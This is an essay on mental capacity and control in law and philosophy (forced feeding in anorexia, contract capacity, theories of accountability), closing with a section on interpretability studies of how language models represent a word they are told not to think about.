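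The judge then had to decide what was in E's best interests. Doctors would have to feed her through a tube for a year or more, using physical restraint or sedation if she resisted. E had told her gastroenterologist that it felt like reliving the sexual abuse she had suffered as a child. The case note *Re E (Medical Treatment)* (2012) gives her chance of a full recovery as between 20 and 30 per cent, while the barristers' summary gives 20 per cent. Her parents asked the judge to let her have some control over the end of her life. He gave more weight to the chance of saving her life, and ruled that doctors could feed her by force.

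The judge admitted that someone with severe anorexia may be in a Catch-22, since by deciding not to eat she proves that she cannot decide. Later cases show how easily this can happen. *Anorexia nervosa and capacity*, a note by the law firm Hill Dickinson about a woman called Beatrice, quotes Mr Justice Mostyn's remark that there was "nothing to put on the scales objectively in favour of starvation". That is an argument that her choice was wrong, which under the Act is not enough to show that she lacked capacity. Patients may also see benefits in anorexia. 39 Essex Chambers report that another woman, AB, said in 2019 that it dulled her feelings and let her feel secure and successful.

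The evidence about E was better. The court's expert thought that she did not want to eat but did not want to die either, so her refusal, like Miss MB's, may have defeated something else she wanted. But 39 Essex Chambers' *Table of Anorexia Cases* (2024) records that she had called her life "pure torment". In the months before she signed her October refusal, she had reluctantly gone along with tube feeding and gained weight to improve her chances of being found to have capacity. She seems to have been able then to put another aim ahead of her fear of gaining weight, although doctors could have fed her anyway.

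A finding of incapacity covers particular decisions, so a person can lose the right to decide about one self-destructive habit and keep it for another. In AB's case, both sides agreed that she could conduct her own court case, but her hospital argued that she could not weigh the need to gain weight. Ms X had anorexia and drank heavily, and both doctors thought that she could weigh decisions about alcohol but not about her anorexia.

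Incapacity does not always lead to forced treatment either. Later in 2012 another judge allowed doctors not to feed a woman called L if she resisted. 39 Essex Chambers' *The NHS Trust v L & Others* contrasts her almost non-existent prospect of recovery with E's. Kitzinger (2024), an observer of the Court of Protection, reports a hearing about Pam, whose hospital trust argued that she lacked capacity but also asked for permission to stop forcing anorexia treatment on her. A patient who has lost the right to decide can still get what she asks for if a judge agrees that it is best for her.

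### Mrs Ortelere's pension

Grace Ortelere had taught in New York City's schools since 1924. She had a breakdown in March 1964, and her psychiatrist diagnosed a psychotic depression. Her husband of 38 years gave up his job as an electrician to look after her. Under the pension arrangement she had chosen in 1958, he would receive whatever remained of her retirement reserve if she died first.

On 11 February 1965 she replaced her pension option with one that paid her $450 a month instead of $375, but paid nothing after her death. Her husband took her to the office without knowing why she was going, and did not ask because he feared upsetting her. She died less than two months later, and the remaining reserve of about $62,000 stayed with the pension system. He sued to undo her choice.

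In *Ortelere v. Teachers' Retirement Board* (1969), a husband challenged his wife's choice of pension benefits before the New York Court of Appeals. She had sent the pension board eight precise questions about her options three days before she signed, and Judge Breitel accepted that she had "complete cognitive judgment or awareness" when she chose. That would have defeated her husband's claim under New York's traditional test, which was largely cognitive. But Breitel thought the test depended on nineteenth-century psychology and left out people whose illness kept them from controlling their conduct. He noted that courts and legislatures were already moving beyond the M'Naghten insanity test in criminal law.

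He knew of only one New York judge who had openly taken this approach before. In *Faber v. Sweet Style Mfg. Corp.* (1963), the judge released a man from a contract to buy land because the man had made it in a manic phase, under the compulsion of his illness.

Breitel added two limits, because people who make bargains in good faith need to be able to rely on them. The illness had to be a psychosis, and the other side had to have known of it or had reason to know. The board met the second condition, since it or the city's Board of Education knew that she was on medical leave. The court voted four to two to order a new trial under the broader test, which left her husband's claim undecided.

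Judge Jasen, in dissent, thought the choice made sense. The couple had little else to live on, the extra $75 a month raised her pension by 20 per cent, and nothing showed that she expected to die soon. He also feared that the new rule would expose many contracts to "psychological attack".

The letter gives some support to Jasen's argument. Several of its questions concerned an option that would provide for a woman 27 years younger than Mrs Ortelere, so she could still think about what would happen after her death three days before she signed. The letter is also hard to reconcile with her psychiatrist's evidence that she could not make any decision. But he had treated her for months, and he described patients who could not decide whether to get out of bed. *Ortelere v. Teachers' Retirement Board*, a dissent in the lower court, records the trial judge's remark that the board had offered no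 credible evidence to contradict him.

Breitel took his second limit from a draft of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law. The rule is in section 15 of the final version, published in 1981. A person can escape a contract if mental illness or defect left him unable to understand it in a reasonable manner. If he understood it but his condition left him "unable to act in a reasonable manner", he can escape only if the other party had reason to know of the condition. If the terms were fair and the other party did not know of his condition, he may lose this right once unwinding the deal would be unjust.

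The drafters illustrated the section with a teacher much like Mrs Ortelere. She fully understands the pension plan, but her illness prevents her from basing a decision on the prospect of dying before her husband. This is close to what English law means by being unable to use or weigh information. The rule would be little help to John, the man with ADHD who bought a house on impulse, because ADHD is not a psychosis and a seller who saw only an eager buyer would have no reason to know of it.

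Courts can also demand strong proof. In *Sparrow v. Demonico* (2012), the highest court in Massachusetts accepted that even a temporary condition could make a contract voidable. But it enforced a settlement even though one party had cried during the mediation, because she had no medical evidence that she lacked capacity.

### People who reason well in an interview

Miss MB's panic was obvious to everyone in the room, but some people's difficulties are easy to miss. *Executive function* is the group of abilities people use to plan, hold back an impulse and carry out an intention. A brain injury can damage it while leaving speech and general knowledge intact. Suppose a man with such an injury explains to a social worker why he must never give his bank card to strangers, then that evening hands it to someone he has just met in a pub.

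*Executive function and mental capacity practice considerations* (2025), a guide for capacity assessors, warns that someone who weighs facts well in an interview may still lack capacity if they fail to apply those facts in daily life. A series of apparently unwise decisions could be evidence of this. According to the practice note *Executive Function* (2024), reviews of how services had protected vulnerable adults have recommended improving staff's understanding of the problem.

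Executive dysfunction is hard to bring within the Act because section 3 concerns making a decision, not carrying it out. A man who decides to stop drinking and then drinks has made a decision and failed to keep it, as many people do. One way to bring it within the Act is to treat a person's own record as part of the relevant information. For example, an assessor can tell a man who keeps giving away his card about the last six times he did it and ask what will be different next time. If he can't take that record into account, he may be unable to use or weigh relevant information, but he may have capacity if he admits the problem and accepts the risk.

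Recent rulings limit how far an assessor can reason from a diagnosis. In the Court of Protection's *CT (Capacity), Re* (2025), Mrs Justice Theis allowed an appeal about where a vulnerable man should live and how he should be looked after. Local Government Lawyer's *Senior Court of Protection judge approves adapted checklist for assessing capacity* (2025) reports that she found an "evidential divide" between the clinicians and the social workers over his capacity. According to ICLR (2025), a law reporting body, she ruled that a judge must first identify the information relevant to the decision and ask whether the person can understand, retain and use or weigh it. The judge should ask whether an impairment is the cause only if the person can't. The first judge had combined these two stages, which is circular and risks finding that everyone with an impairment lacks capacity.

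For the man with the bank card, this means the assessor must first show that he cannot use what he knows when someone asks for his card, rather than start with a scan showing brain damage. The evidence might come from bank records or from people who live with him.

But records alone may not be enough. Karim and Hurst's *Presumption of capacity* explains that in *Macpherson v Sunderland City Council* (2025), Theis gave little weight to expert opinions based only on papers. She also held that the presumption of capacity still applies to someone who refuses to be assessed or behaves badly. Seeing a person several times is better than seeing them once. The Court of Protection (2025) dismissed a council's application about AW, a young woman who had just turned 18, because the evidence was that she had capacity. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report October 2025* (2025) notes that the independent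 expert found her able to use and weigh information all three times he assessed her. Repeated interviews can reveal that someone's capacity comes and goes, but they could miss a person who is unable to use and weigh information only outside the interview room.

### Opposite consequences in criminal and civil law

Breitel called Mrs Ortelere's case the civil parallel to criminal responsibility, but impaired control has nearly opposite consequences in the two areas. A control test lets a defendant escape conviction if he could not control himself, as Lyons wanted his judges to find. A patient who cannot control her behaviour loses the power to decide, so E wanted the court to find that she could control hers.

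| Rule | Mental illness prevents understanding | The person understands but cannot act on it |
|---|---|---|
| M'Naghten | not guilty by reason of insanity | guilty |
| Model Penal Code | not guilty by reason of insanity | not guilty by reason of insanity |
| *Mental Capacity Act 2005* | others may decide for her | others may decide for her, if she cannot use or weigh the information |
| Restatement section 15 | she can undo the contract | she can undo it only if the other party had reason to know |

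Judge Gee worried that defendants would pretend to have lost control, whereas a patient like E has good reason to mislead an assessor by seeming more in control than she is. Mrs Ortelere was dead when her case was heard, and it was her husband who stood to gain from a finding that she had been incapable.

English law has no control test of insanity, yet an English judge let doctors feed E by force after finding that a compulsion overpowered her other thoughts. Similarly, Kansas has no control test but can confine offenders like Michael Crane because they struggle to control themselves.

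Civil courts have some advantages over criminal courts in judging control. A jury must work out what happened in a defendant's mind on one occasion, often months earlier, whereas doctors can talk to a patient while she is deciding and, if the matter isn't urgent, wait for a panic to pass. A finding of incapacity can also be limited to one decision, and Miss MB's had to last only a single night. But a mistaken finding can allow doctors to restrain a woman who has done nothing wrong and was capable of refusing.

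### The disability convention

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which Britain ratified in 2009, guarantees disabled people "legal capacity on an equal basis with others". In its General Comment No. 1 (2014), the UN committee that monitors the convention argued that tests like section 3 breach this guarantee. It objected that states apply such tests mainly to disabled people, claim to know the inner workings of their minds, and then deny a basic right to those who fail. In the committee's view, states should help people make their own decisions instead of deciding for them. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences, not their opinion of her best interests.

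The objection is strongest against section 2. Suppose two women refuse a caesarean and neither can think about the risk to her baby, one because of a phobia and the other because her domineering mother has told her to refuse. Only the first has an obvious impairment of the mind, so the Act would let doctors override her but probably not the second, though judges have other powers to protect adults from undue pressure. A related problem arose with E's document, in which she wrote down her wishes in advance, the kind of planning the committee recommends. Although the law presumed that she was capable, she could not rely on the document because nobody had assessed her capacity.

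People who have capacity can wait a long time for a court to confirm it. In *Nottinghamshire County Council v JW & Anor* (2026), the Court of Protection found that a married woman of 57 had capacity in all material areas, fifteen months after the judge's first full judgment in the proceedings.

Defenders of the Act can reply that it does not take rights away because of a diagnosis. The person must be unable to make the particular decision, and *CT* requires judges to establish that before they consider the cause. When Peter Jackson considered E's best interests, he also refused to accept that doctors must try every possible treatment before letting her die, because that would deny people without capacity a choice that others have.

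A person's will and preferences can also conflict, which is a harder problem for the committee. Miss MB wanted the caesarean but refused the only ways of having it. Respecting her refusal would have meant ignoring her consent forms, and having the operation may well have been the best interpretation of what she wanted. If so, the committee's approach could lead to the same result as the court's, though others would still be deciding for her over her objections.

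The Essex Autonomy Project, a University of Essex research group, took a position between the two in 2014. It agreed that the Act discriminates by limiting incapacity to people with an impairment and gives too little weight to what they want. But it did not accept that the convention forbids every decision made on someone else's behalf.

Removing the impairment requirement would answer the complaint of unequal treatment, but it would also let courts overrule more people. Practical help does not have this drawback. Miss MB's barrister argued that there had been plenty of time to investigate her capacity before anyone went to court. The hospital had known about her fear for eight weeks and could have offered her treatment for it in that time.

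## What kind of control accountability requires

Philosophers disagree about what kind of control a person needs to be accountable for something, meaning open to blame if it was wrong. People can lack control in different ways. In the operating theatre, Miss MB could not think about anything but the mask. Anna cannot keep a frightening picture out of her mind, though she can keep her hands still. John Davidson may be able to delay a tic, but not for a whole evening.

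There are at least five proposals about what control a person needs to be accountable for what he did. He might need control over which thoughts arise in his mind. He might need to be able to recognise reasons and act on them, or he might need to identify with the motive that moved him. Perhaps he needs no control at all, so long as what he did expresses his judgement. Or he might need a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong.

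We can test these on Anna's mental image of throwing her son down the stairs, Davidson's slur, Lyons's prescription frauds, the house John bought on impulse, Grimsley's drunk driving and Miss MB's refusal of the mask. Anna and Miss MB did nothing wrong. The questions in their cases are whether anyone could blame Anna for having the image, and whether Miss MB's refusal was her own decision in a sense that would let others hold her to it.

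### Control over which thoughts arise

In *The myth of cognitive agency*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2013) argues that people control their thoughts much less than they suppose. He calls this control *mental autonomy*. A person has it when he can steer his attention or thinking towards a goal, could stop whatever is going on in his mind, and knows that he could. Someone adding up a bill in his head has mental autonomy, but he loses it if he drifts into a daydream without noticing, because he cannot decide to stop something he is unaware of. Metzinger claims that people lack mental autonomy for about two thirds of their conscious lives, and that most conscious thought is more like a heartbeat than an action.

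His main evidence comes from studies that interrupt people during the day. In *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind*, Killingsworth and Gilbert (2010) used a phone app to ask 2,250 adults whether they were thinking about something other than what they were doing. They were in 46.9 per cent of the samples. In a later study, *The brief mind wandering three-factor scale (BMW-3)*, participants answered up to six prompts a day for a week and were off task 33.6 per cent of the time.

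Metzinger assumes that people lack mental autonomy for 40 per cent of a 16-hour waking day, or 384 minutes. He then adds 247 minutes of dreams and other thoughts during sleep, for a total of 631 out of 1,207 conscious minutes, or about 52 per cent. His "two thirds" may come from using all 24 hours and counting dreamless sleep as time without autonomy, which gives 60 per cent. On his own assumption, people have mental autonomy for most of their waking life.

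The 40 per cent figure is uncertain too. In *How pervasive is mind wandering, really?*, Seli, Beaty and colleagues (2018) obtained figures from about 10 to 60 per cent by changing the answers participants could choose from and the assumptions about how people judge whether they are on task. If we put those two figures into Metzinger's sum, people lack mental autonomy for between 28 and 68 per cent of their conscious lives.

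These studies also measure something slightly different from a loss of control. A woman who plans her sister's party while washing up is thinking about something other than the dishes, but perhaps on purpose. Metzinger (2015), in *M-Autonomy*, accepts that someone who "tunes out", letting his mind drift while knowing he could stop, keeps his mental autonomy. Only someone who "zones out", unaware that his mind has wandered, loses it. Killingsworth and Gilbert's question does not distinguish tuning out from zoning out.

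If a driver hit a cyclist while daydreaming, we would blame him for daydreaming. Yet the daydreaming alone would give him an excuse if accountability required mental autonomy at the time of the act.

Control over which thoughts arise is an even stricter requirement, and nobody meets it. To choose a thought before it arrived, a person would already have to be thinking it. If accountability required such control, Anna and Davidson would have an excuse, but so would Jake Versteeg, who forced himself on a woman while she told him to stop, and anyone who spent a month planning a robbery.

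### Noticing a thought and stopping it

A more modest requirement would be that a person can notice a train of thought and stop it. Metzinger calls the ability to stop it *veto control* and considers it central to mental autonomy. This requirement suits cases like Gilberto Valle's, in which we blame someone for dwelling on a thought.

People cannot decide to notice that they are daydreaming. Metzinger suspects that an unconscious event often ends a daydream, and that the person then wrongly feels he ended it himself. If accountability for a car accident required veto control (the ability to stop the daydream) at the moment of the accident, daydreaming would excuse the driver.

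Metzinger's later article suggests a solution. He argues that people whose minds wander keep the ability to stop and lose only their awareness of having it. They remain persons throughout because they still have that potential. On this reading, we can hold the driver accountable if he has the ability in general and did too little to protect it, for example by driving while exhausted.

But the ability to stop a thought is a poor requirement for accountability for acts. A thief who cannot stop thinking about a necklace is still accountable for taking it if he could have left it alone. Davidson may be able to drop any train of thought and still have tics. An unstoppable thought matters to accountability for an act mainly when it crowds out all other thoughts, as Miss MB's panic did, because the person can then no longer consider reasons to act differently.

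### Responding to reasons

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person is accountable for an act if the process that produces it, such as ordinary deliberation, is his own and responds to reasons. They divide this responsiveness into two abilities and set a different standard for each.

The process must lead the person to recognise reasons *regularly*, including some moral ones, in a pattern that other people can understand. A man who saw a £50 fine as a reason not to park somewhere, but did not see a £500 fine as one, would fail this test. The standard for acting on reasons is much lower, since there need only be *some* good reason to do otherwise on which the person would really act.

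Fischer and Ravizza set a low standard for acting on the reasons one recognises, because of weakness of will. Someone who knows he should stop gossiping but almost never does is still accountable for his gossip. He would be excused if accountability required people to usually act on the reasons they recognise. Fischer and Ravizza also held that a process able to react to one good reason can react to any.

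Their account works well for Kenneth Parks, who killed his mother-in-law in his sleep. He could not have recognised anything she said as a reason to stop. It also explains Miss MB's case, since the danger to her baby could not influence her while she panicked.

Alfred Mele objected to Fischer and Ravizza's standard with the example of Fred, an agoraphobic who has not left his house for ten years. Fred would not go out even for his daughter's wedding, but he would if the house caught fire. He would therefore act on one good reason, so by their standard he is accountable for missing the wedding. Davidson seems to be in the same position. Children with Tourette syndrome held back most of their tics to earn tokens, so tics like his probably respond to some incentives.

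Fischer and Ravizza allowed that an extreme incentive may give someone energy or focus that he normally lacks, so that a different process takes over. If the fire does this to Fred, his escape shows nothing about the process that kept him at home. But this reply needs a rule for telling one process from another, because otherwise a defender can claim a new process whenever the verdict looks wrong. A defender can also say that Fred is accountable but not to blame, because going out is so hard for him. This is more plausible, but it requires another account of when difficulty removes blame.

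Many later writers have raised the standard instead. Morse and Brink disagree about control tests, but both want a moderate standard. Morse argues that a strong requirement would demand too much of people, while a weak one would hold people responsible when they do not deserve blame. If the test is how someone would respond to the incentives he might ordinarily meet, Fred has an excuse, and so does Davidson for an evening of suppressed tics.

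Even then, Lyons is harder to classify. Murphy and Washington (2022), in *Agency in Mental Illness and Cognitive Disability*, discuss the psychologist Gene Heyman's view that addicts make decisions in a basically normal way, but one at a time. An addict tells himself that this is a special occasion, or that he will stop tomorrow, so each dose may seem worth taking on its own, even though he would reject the pattern if he considered it as a whole. If Lyons made decisions this way, he may have responded to reasons on each of the twelve occasions for which prosecutors charged him, yet been unable to act on his reasons for giving up the drug. Fischer and Ravizza's standard does not specify how long a period of conduct to consider.

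### Identifying with one's motive

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt described two addicts whose cravings are equally strong. The *unwilling addict* wants the drug but also wants not to take it, and he wants to act on the second desire. He struggles against the craving but takes the drug anyway. The *willing addict* is happy with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Neither could stop, but Frankfurt thought the willing addict might be responsible for taking the drug, because he wants to act on the desire that moves him. Frankfurt called siding with a desire in this way *identification*.

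If the two men would respond to the same incentives, they are equally reasons-responsive, yet many people would judge them differently. Identification also gives a simple explanation of why we excuse Davidson, who hates racists and the word he shouted. Schroeder reached the same verdict on tics without relying on what the person approves of.

Some people approve of their compulsions. King and May (2018), in *Moral Responsibility & Mental Illness*, imagine a man with OCD who breaks his promise to attend his daughter's piano recital because he is washing his hands. On a view like Frankfurt's, he probably has an excuse if the washing feels alien to him, but he may have none if he endorses a life of meticulous cleanliness. The patients who see least wrong with their rituals are often the most severely ill, so on this view the sickest patients could be the most accountable. Jared Smith, who studies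 OCD, adds that philosophers have long treated obsessions as typical examples of something outside the self, although their own theories imply that obsessions belong to the person who has them.

People can also disown a motive and still have no excuse for acting on it. A man who hits his wife in a rage may despise his temper and sincerely want to be free of it, but that does not excuse him if he could have left the room.

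Besides approval, Frankfurt later required that the person be *wholehearted*, meaning that he has no unresolved conflict about the desire. This does not solve the case of the proud hand-washer, who may have no such conflict. Susan Wolf proposed in 1987 that a responsible person must also be sane, by which she meant able to recognise what is true and what is valuable. Her condition could excuse the hand-washer, since he badly misjudges the danger of dirt. But his responsibility would then depend mostly on his ability to recognise reasons, and little on whether he approves of the washing.

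Grimsley's case raises a different problem for Frankfurt. Jennifer may have been content to drink while Robin would have been appalled, so we cannot say what Grimsley identified with until we answer Saks's question about how many people she was.

### Answering for one's judgements

Angela Smith and Pamela Hieronymi deny that accountability always depends on this kind of control. A person who looks out of the window and sees rain doesn't decide to believe that it is raining, but we can still ask him why he believes it. According to Hieronymi, someone who believes or intends something has settled a question for himself, such as whether it is raining or whether to go out, so others can ask for his reasons. Smith extends this to fear, contempt, gratitude and even what a person notices or forgets. On her view, we are responsible for whatever reflects our judgement about what is true or what matters.

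Suppose a man feels contempt for his Black colleagues. He did not choose the feeling and cannot get rid of it by willpower. But the contempt consists partly in thinking them inferior, and others can ask him to defend that opinion. It would make no sense to ask Davidson to defend a tic or Anna to defend picturing the stairs, because neither the tic nor the image expresses an opinion. Angela Smith and Hieronymi can therefore distinguish the bigot from Davidson and Anna even if none of the three had any control.

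Fear is a harder case for them. Someone who is afraid of a needle seems to judge it dangerous, so Miss MB might have to answer for a panic that she could not stop. Compulsions raise the same problem, but researchers disagree about how much judgement they involve, and Murphy and Washington contrast two explanations. Claire Gillan thinks compulsions are habits triggered directly by something in the surroundings, without any further goal. If so, a patient would have no judgement to defend. Robert Noggle thinks the states behind compulsions are much like beliefs, since people who fear contamination wash and people who fear an unlocked door check it. On his account, the patient may have a judgement to defend, even if she finds it just as hard to stop.

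The case of Andrea Yates is a more serious test, since drowning her children expressed her judgement that this would save them from hell. Defenders of answerability reply that asking someone for her reasons is only the beginning. When we ask Yates for hers, we find a delusion and no cruelty, which affects how we should treat her. This is a good reply, but it means that a person can be answerable without being to blame. So knowing that an act expressed a judgement is not enough to decide whether illness or difficulty removes the blame.

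### A fair opportunity to avoid wrongdoing

Hart thought the state should punish people only if, when they acted, they had normal capacities for obeying the law and a fair opportunity to use them. Brink develops this into a general account in which a person must be competent to recognise reasons and act on them, and his situation must give him a reasonable chance to do so.

A bank clerk who hands over the money at gunpoint shows why a person's situation matters. He recognises reasons and is acting on a good one, but he has an excuse because the robber has left him no reasonable alternative.

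Fair opportunity also explains why prior fault matters. The driver with epilepsy had a chance to avoid a crash when his doctor told him not to drive, while Davidson had no fair way to make sure he avoided the slur. When Koi asks whether John had access to a method of self-control that would have worked, the question is about his opportunities.

Morse accepts that capacities and circumstances both matter but does not see what the idea of fair opportunity adds to them. He compares it to a psychiatric diagnosis, which follows automatically once a patient's symptoms meet the criteria and adds no further information. Likewise, if Lyons could recognise reasons and act on them, and nobody was threatening him, Morse thinks there is no need to ask separately whether he had a fair opportunity.

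The case of Miles Harrison, who forgot his son in a hot car, illustrates Morse's worry. Harrison could have left himself a reminder on any morning, so in one sense he had plenty of opportunity to prevent this. A defender of Hart and Brink can reply that an opportunity is not fair if the person has no reason to look for it. That seems right, but we can't call the opportunity fair or unfair until we decide how much foresight to expect of parents.

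Brink's idea of fair opportunity still helps explain why access to treatment matters to an excuse. If two men have the same addiction and commit the same fraud, but only one lives near a clinic that would treat him, the other has the better excuse. Morse could add access to treatment to his list of criteria, but he would need fair opportunity, or some other reason, to justify including it. According to Morse, Brink also thinks it an advantage that Brink's criteria do not depend on whether people feel resentment. Morse doubts that they are so independent, because our feelings about blame and our rules for it keep changing each other.

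### The six cases compared

The table shows whether each person meets each requirement, and so would be accountable if that requirement were the right one. The column on reasons uses Fischer and Ravizza's low standard for acting on reasons.

| Case | Controls which thoughts arise | Responds to reasons | Identifies with the motive | Expresses a judgement | Had a fair opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
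| Anna's picture | no | no | no | no | no |
| Davidson's slur | no | probably | no | no | no |
| Lyons's frauds | no | yes | unknown | yes | disputed |
| John's house | no | yes | unclear | yes | depends on what he had learned from earlier purchases |
| Grimsley's drive | no | yes | Jennifer perhaps, Robin no | yes, if she was one person | probably, if she knew that Jennifer drank |
| Miss MB's refusal | no | no | no | arguably | no |

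All five accounts agree about Anna. They disagree most about Lyons, John and Grimsley, and much of that disagreement depends on facts that nobody established. We do not know how Lyons felt about his addiction or whether he could have found treatment.

### What a diagnosis leaves open

King and May argue against what they call the *Naïve view*, that having a mental disorder in itself indicates something about a person's responsibility. They consider theories of responsibility based on free choice, on control, and on how well an act fits the rest of the person's character, and argue that none of them lets us infer from a disorder alone that someone has an excuse.

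King and May give the example of a man with narcolepsy who drops a priceless vase when his muscles suddenly give way. He has a complete excuse. If a man with OCD dropped the same vase, his disorder would usually not excuse him, because intrusive thoughts do not normally loosen a person's grip. A disorder excuses only if it impairs an ability that matters to responsibility and the impairment contributes to the particular act. Even then, the ability may be weaker than usual without being absent. King and May suggest that ADHD may sometimes limit a person's focus no more than being tired or upset would.

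Disorders also differ in how long their effects last and how many abilities they affect. A phobia comes in episodes and leaves most of a person's abilities intact, whereas an attack of narcolepsy briefly removes nearly all of them. Severe schizophrenia can have wide and lasting effects, but King and May point out that even these may have been absent when the person acted.

King and May think a disorder can occasionally increase responsibility. Saul, who has OCD and worries constantly about locks, leaves his door unlocked, and raccoons ransack the house. They suggest we might blame him more than someone who rarely thinks about locks. This example is less convincing than the vase example, because a therapist may have told Saul to leave the house without checking.

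Learning that the man who dropped the vase has narcolepsy makes his excuse more believable, so King and May go too far when they conclude that a diagnosis "tells us nothing" about someone's responsibility. Murphy and Washington broadly agree with King and May, but observe that this view comes close to denying that any disorder exempts people from responsibility. Severe psychosis or advanced dementia can disrupt memory, attention and planning so badly that blame no longer makes sense. But Murphy and Washington would not presume this from a diagnosis alone, because they think treating a responsible person as though he were not an agent is worse than the opposite mistake.

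The difference between an excuse and an exemption also affects what a person owes afterwards. Murphy and Washington describe an example by Benjamin Kozuch and Michael McKenna in which a woman, Jane, is overwhelmed by anxiety and says something cruel to a colleague. If she could not help it, she has an excuse, but she should still apologise once she has recovered. A person whose condition exempted her might have no such duty. Davidson's attempts to speak to the *Sinners* actors fit Jane's case, since he acted like someone who had an excuse but still owed them an explanation.

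### Questions to ask about any agent

Control over which thoughts arise does not belong among the conditions for accountability, because requiring it would excuse everyone. Identification does not belong there either, at least on its own. The man who hits his wife can disown his motive and still be to blame, and the hand-washer can approve of his and still have an excuse. The other accounts leave these questions:

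1. Could the agent recognise the reasons against the act at the time? This is the least disputed condition, though people disagree about how deep the understanding must be.
2. Could the agent have acted on those reasons, given ordinary incentives, and for as long as the situation required? This is disputed. Mele's Fred shows that responding to one extreme incentive is too little, but nobody has an agreed measure of what is enough, and Morse doubts that this ability is separate from the first.
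3. Did the act express what the agent judged or cared about? This is disputed. Angela Smith and Hieronymi think that it can make someone answerable without control, while others think that blame requires control as well.
4. Did the circumstances leave a reasonable alternative? Most people accept this condition when someone else makes a threat. They disagree about whether pain or withdrawal can have the same effect.
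5. If the agent lost control, was there an earlier step that would have prevented it, and did the agent know of that step and have the means to take it? Courts often rely on this, but King and May note that philosophers still dispute how blame for an earlier failure carries over to the later harm.
6. Which ability failed, how badly, and did that failure contribute to this act? Few would dispute that we should ask this, and a diagnosis alone cannot answer it.
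7. Was the failure limited to some acts or some period, or was it so broad and lasting that the agent should be exempt from blame in general? Most people accept the distinction, but where to draw the line is disputed.

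## Language models told not to think about a word

Anna's therapist can only rely on her report that she has stopped picturing the stairs. Researchers can check a *language model* more directly. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and anyone with access to its inner workings can record the numbers it computes as it runs. Researchers can therefore tell a model not to think about something and examine those numbers while it writes. They use the word "think" in the instruction, but whether anything in the model counts as thinking is a separate question.

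### Copying a sentence and thinking of aquariums

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested nine versions of Claude, a family of models made by Anthropic, where Lindsey works. In one trial, Lindsey told Claude Opus 4.1 to copy an unrelated sentence, to think about aquariums while it wrote, and to write nothing else. In another, Lindsey told it not to think about aquariums. A model that complies writes the same sentence both times, so the instruction can affect only its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally.

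A model handles text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of *layers*. At each layer, the token has its own long list of activations. This list is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow with a direction and a length. Lindsey wanted to know how far the arrow for each copied token pointed towards aquariums.

To find that direction, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about aquariums" and recorded its activations just before it replied. Lindsey did the same with many other words, averaged those results and subtracted the average. This removes whatever the model computes in response to any request of that form. What remains is the *concept vector* for aquariums:

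$$v_{\text{aquariums}} = h_{\text{aquariums}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_{w_i}$$

Here $h_w$ stands for the activations recorded for the word $w$ at a given layer, and $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the other words. Lindsey acknowledges that the vector may carry other meanings. But adding enough of it to a model's activations pushes the model's replies towards the word, so the vector is at least partly related to aquariums.

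Lindsey then compared the concept vector $v$ with the activations $a$ on each token of the copied sentence, using *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(a, v) = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. The answer is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It depends only on the directions of the activations, not their lengths.

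This example uses invented numbers and only two activations per token, while a real model has thousands. Suppose the activations for "Tell me about aquariums" are (4, 6) and the average for other words is (1, 2). Subtracting the average gives the concept vector (3, 4), which has length 5. Under "think", one copied token has activations (10, 0), with length 10, so its cosine with the concept vector is (10 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (10 × 5) = 0.6. Under "don't think", the same token has activations (12, −5), with length 13, so the cosine is (36 − 20) / (13 × 5), or about 0.25. Lindsey's baseline was the cosine with the vectors for unrelated words. If the baseline were 0.05 here, aquariums would be present under both instructions, but more strongly under "think".

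The real results followed the same pattern. In Opus 4.1, about two thirds of the way through the layers, the representation of aquariums was strong when the model was told to think about them and slightly above zero when it was told not to. Lindsey repeated the test with other words and sentences, and on average every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. In most models, the representation also stayed above baseline when the model was told not to think about the word. Single trials varied a good deal, and the representation tended to spike on a few tokens, with no obvious pattern to which ones.

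Older and weaker models showed a larger gap between the two instructions, but this may not mean they had better control. In the Claude 3 models, the word was still present in the final layer, which determines what the model writes next. Lindsey reads this as something like an impulse to say the word. In Opus 4.1, the word had faded to baseline by that layer.

The models responded to what they had been told to do, and not merely to a "don't" or other words near "aquariums". Lindsey checked this with sentences that mention aquariums without giving an order, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". The gap between the positive and negative versions was much smaller or disappeared. Telling the model that it would be rewarded for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction. The effect was weaker when the reward or punishment depended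 on whether the *user* thought about them.

### Whether the forbidden word goes away

Later studies disagree about how much of a forbidden word remains. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that much of it does. They used the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they estimated how a small change in the activations would alter the model's current and later output, and averaged the estimates over a thousand texts. They used these averages to turn any set of activations into a list of words, ranked by how strongly the activations push the model toward outputting them.

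When researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" was the lens's top word at a range of layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The model wrote only the sentence about the painting.

Gurnee and colleagues then compared several kinds of instruction. The target word almost never came top when it was not mentioned. It came top in a substantial share of trials when the model was told to focus on it, and almost as often when it was merely mentioned and the task was to think of an example from a category or to do a sum. When the model was told "Do not think about" the word, it came top about as often as after a bare mention. When the model was told that the word was irrelevant to the task, it came top much less often than after a bare mention in every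 model, though it still did in some trials.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, adds that "damn" and "failure" often appeared alongside the forbidden word, as though the model were recognising its own lapse. That reading is generous, because the lens lists words that the activations dispose a model to say, and a model that has learned from human writing could associate "damn" and "failure" with trying and failing not to think of something.

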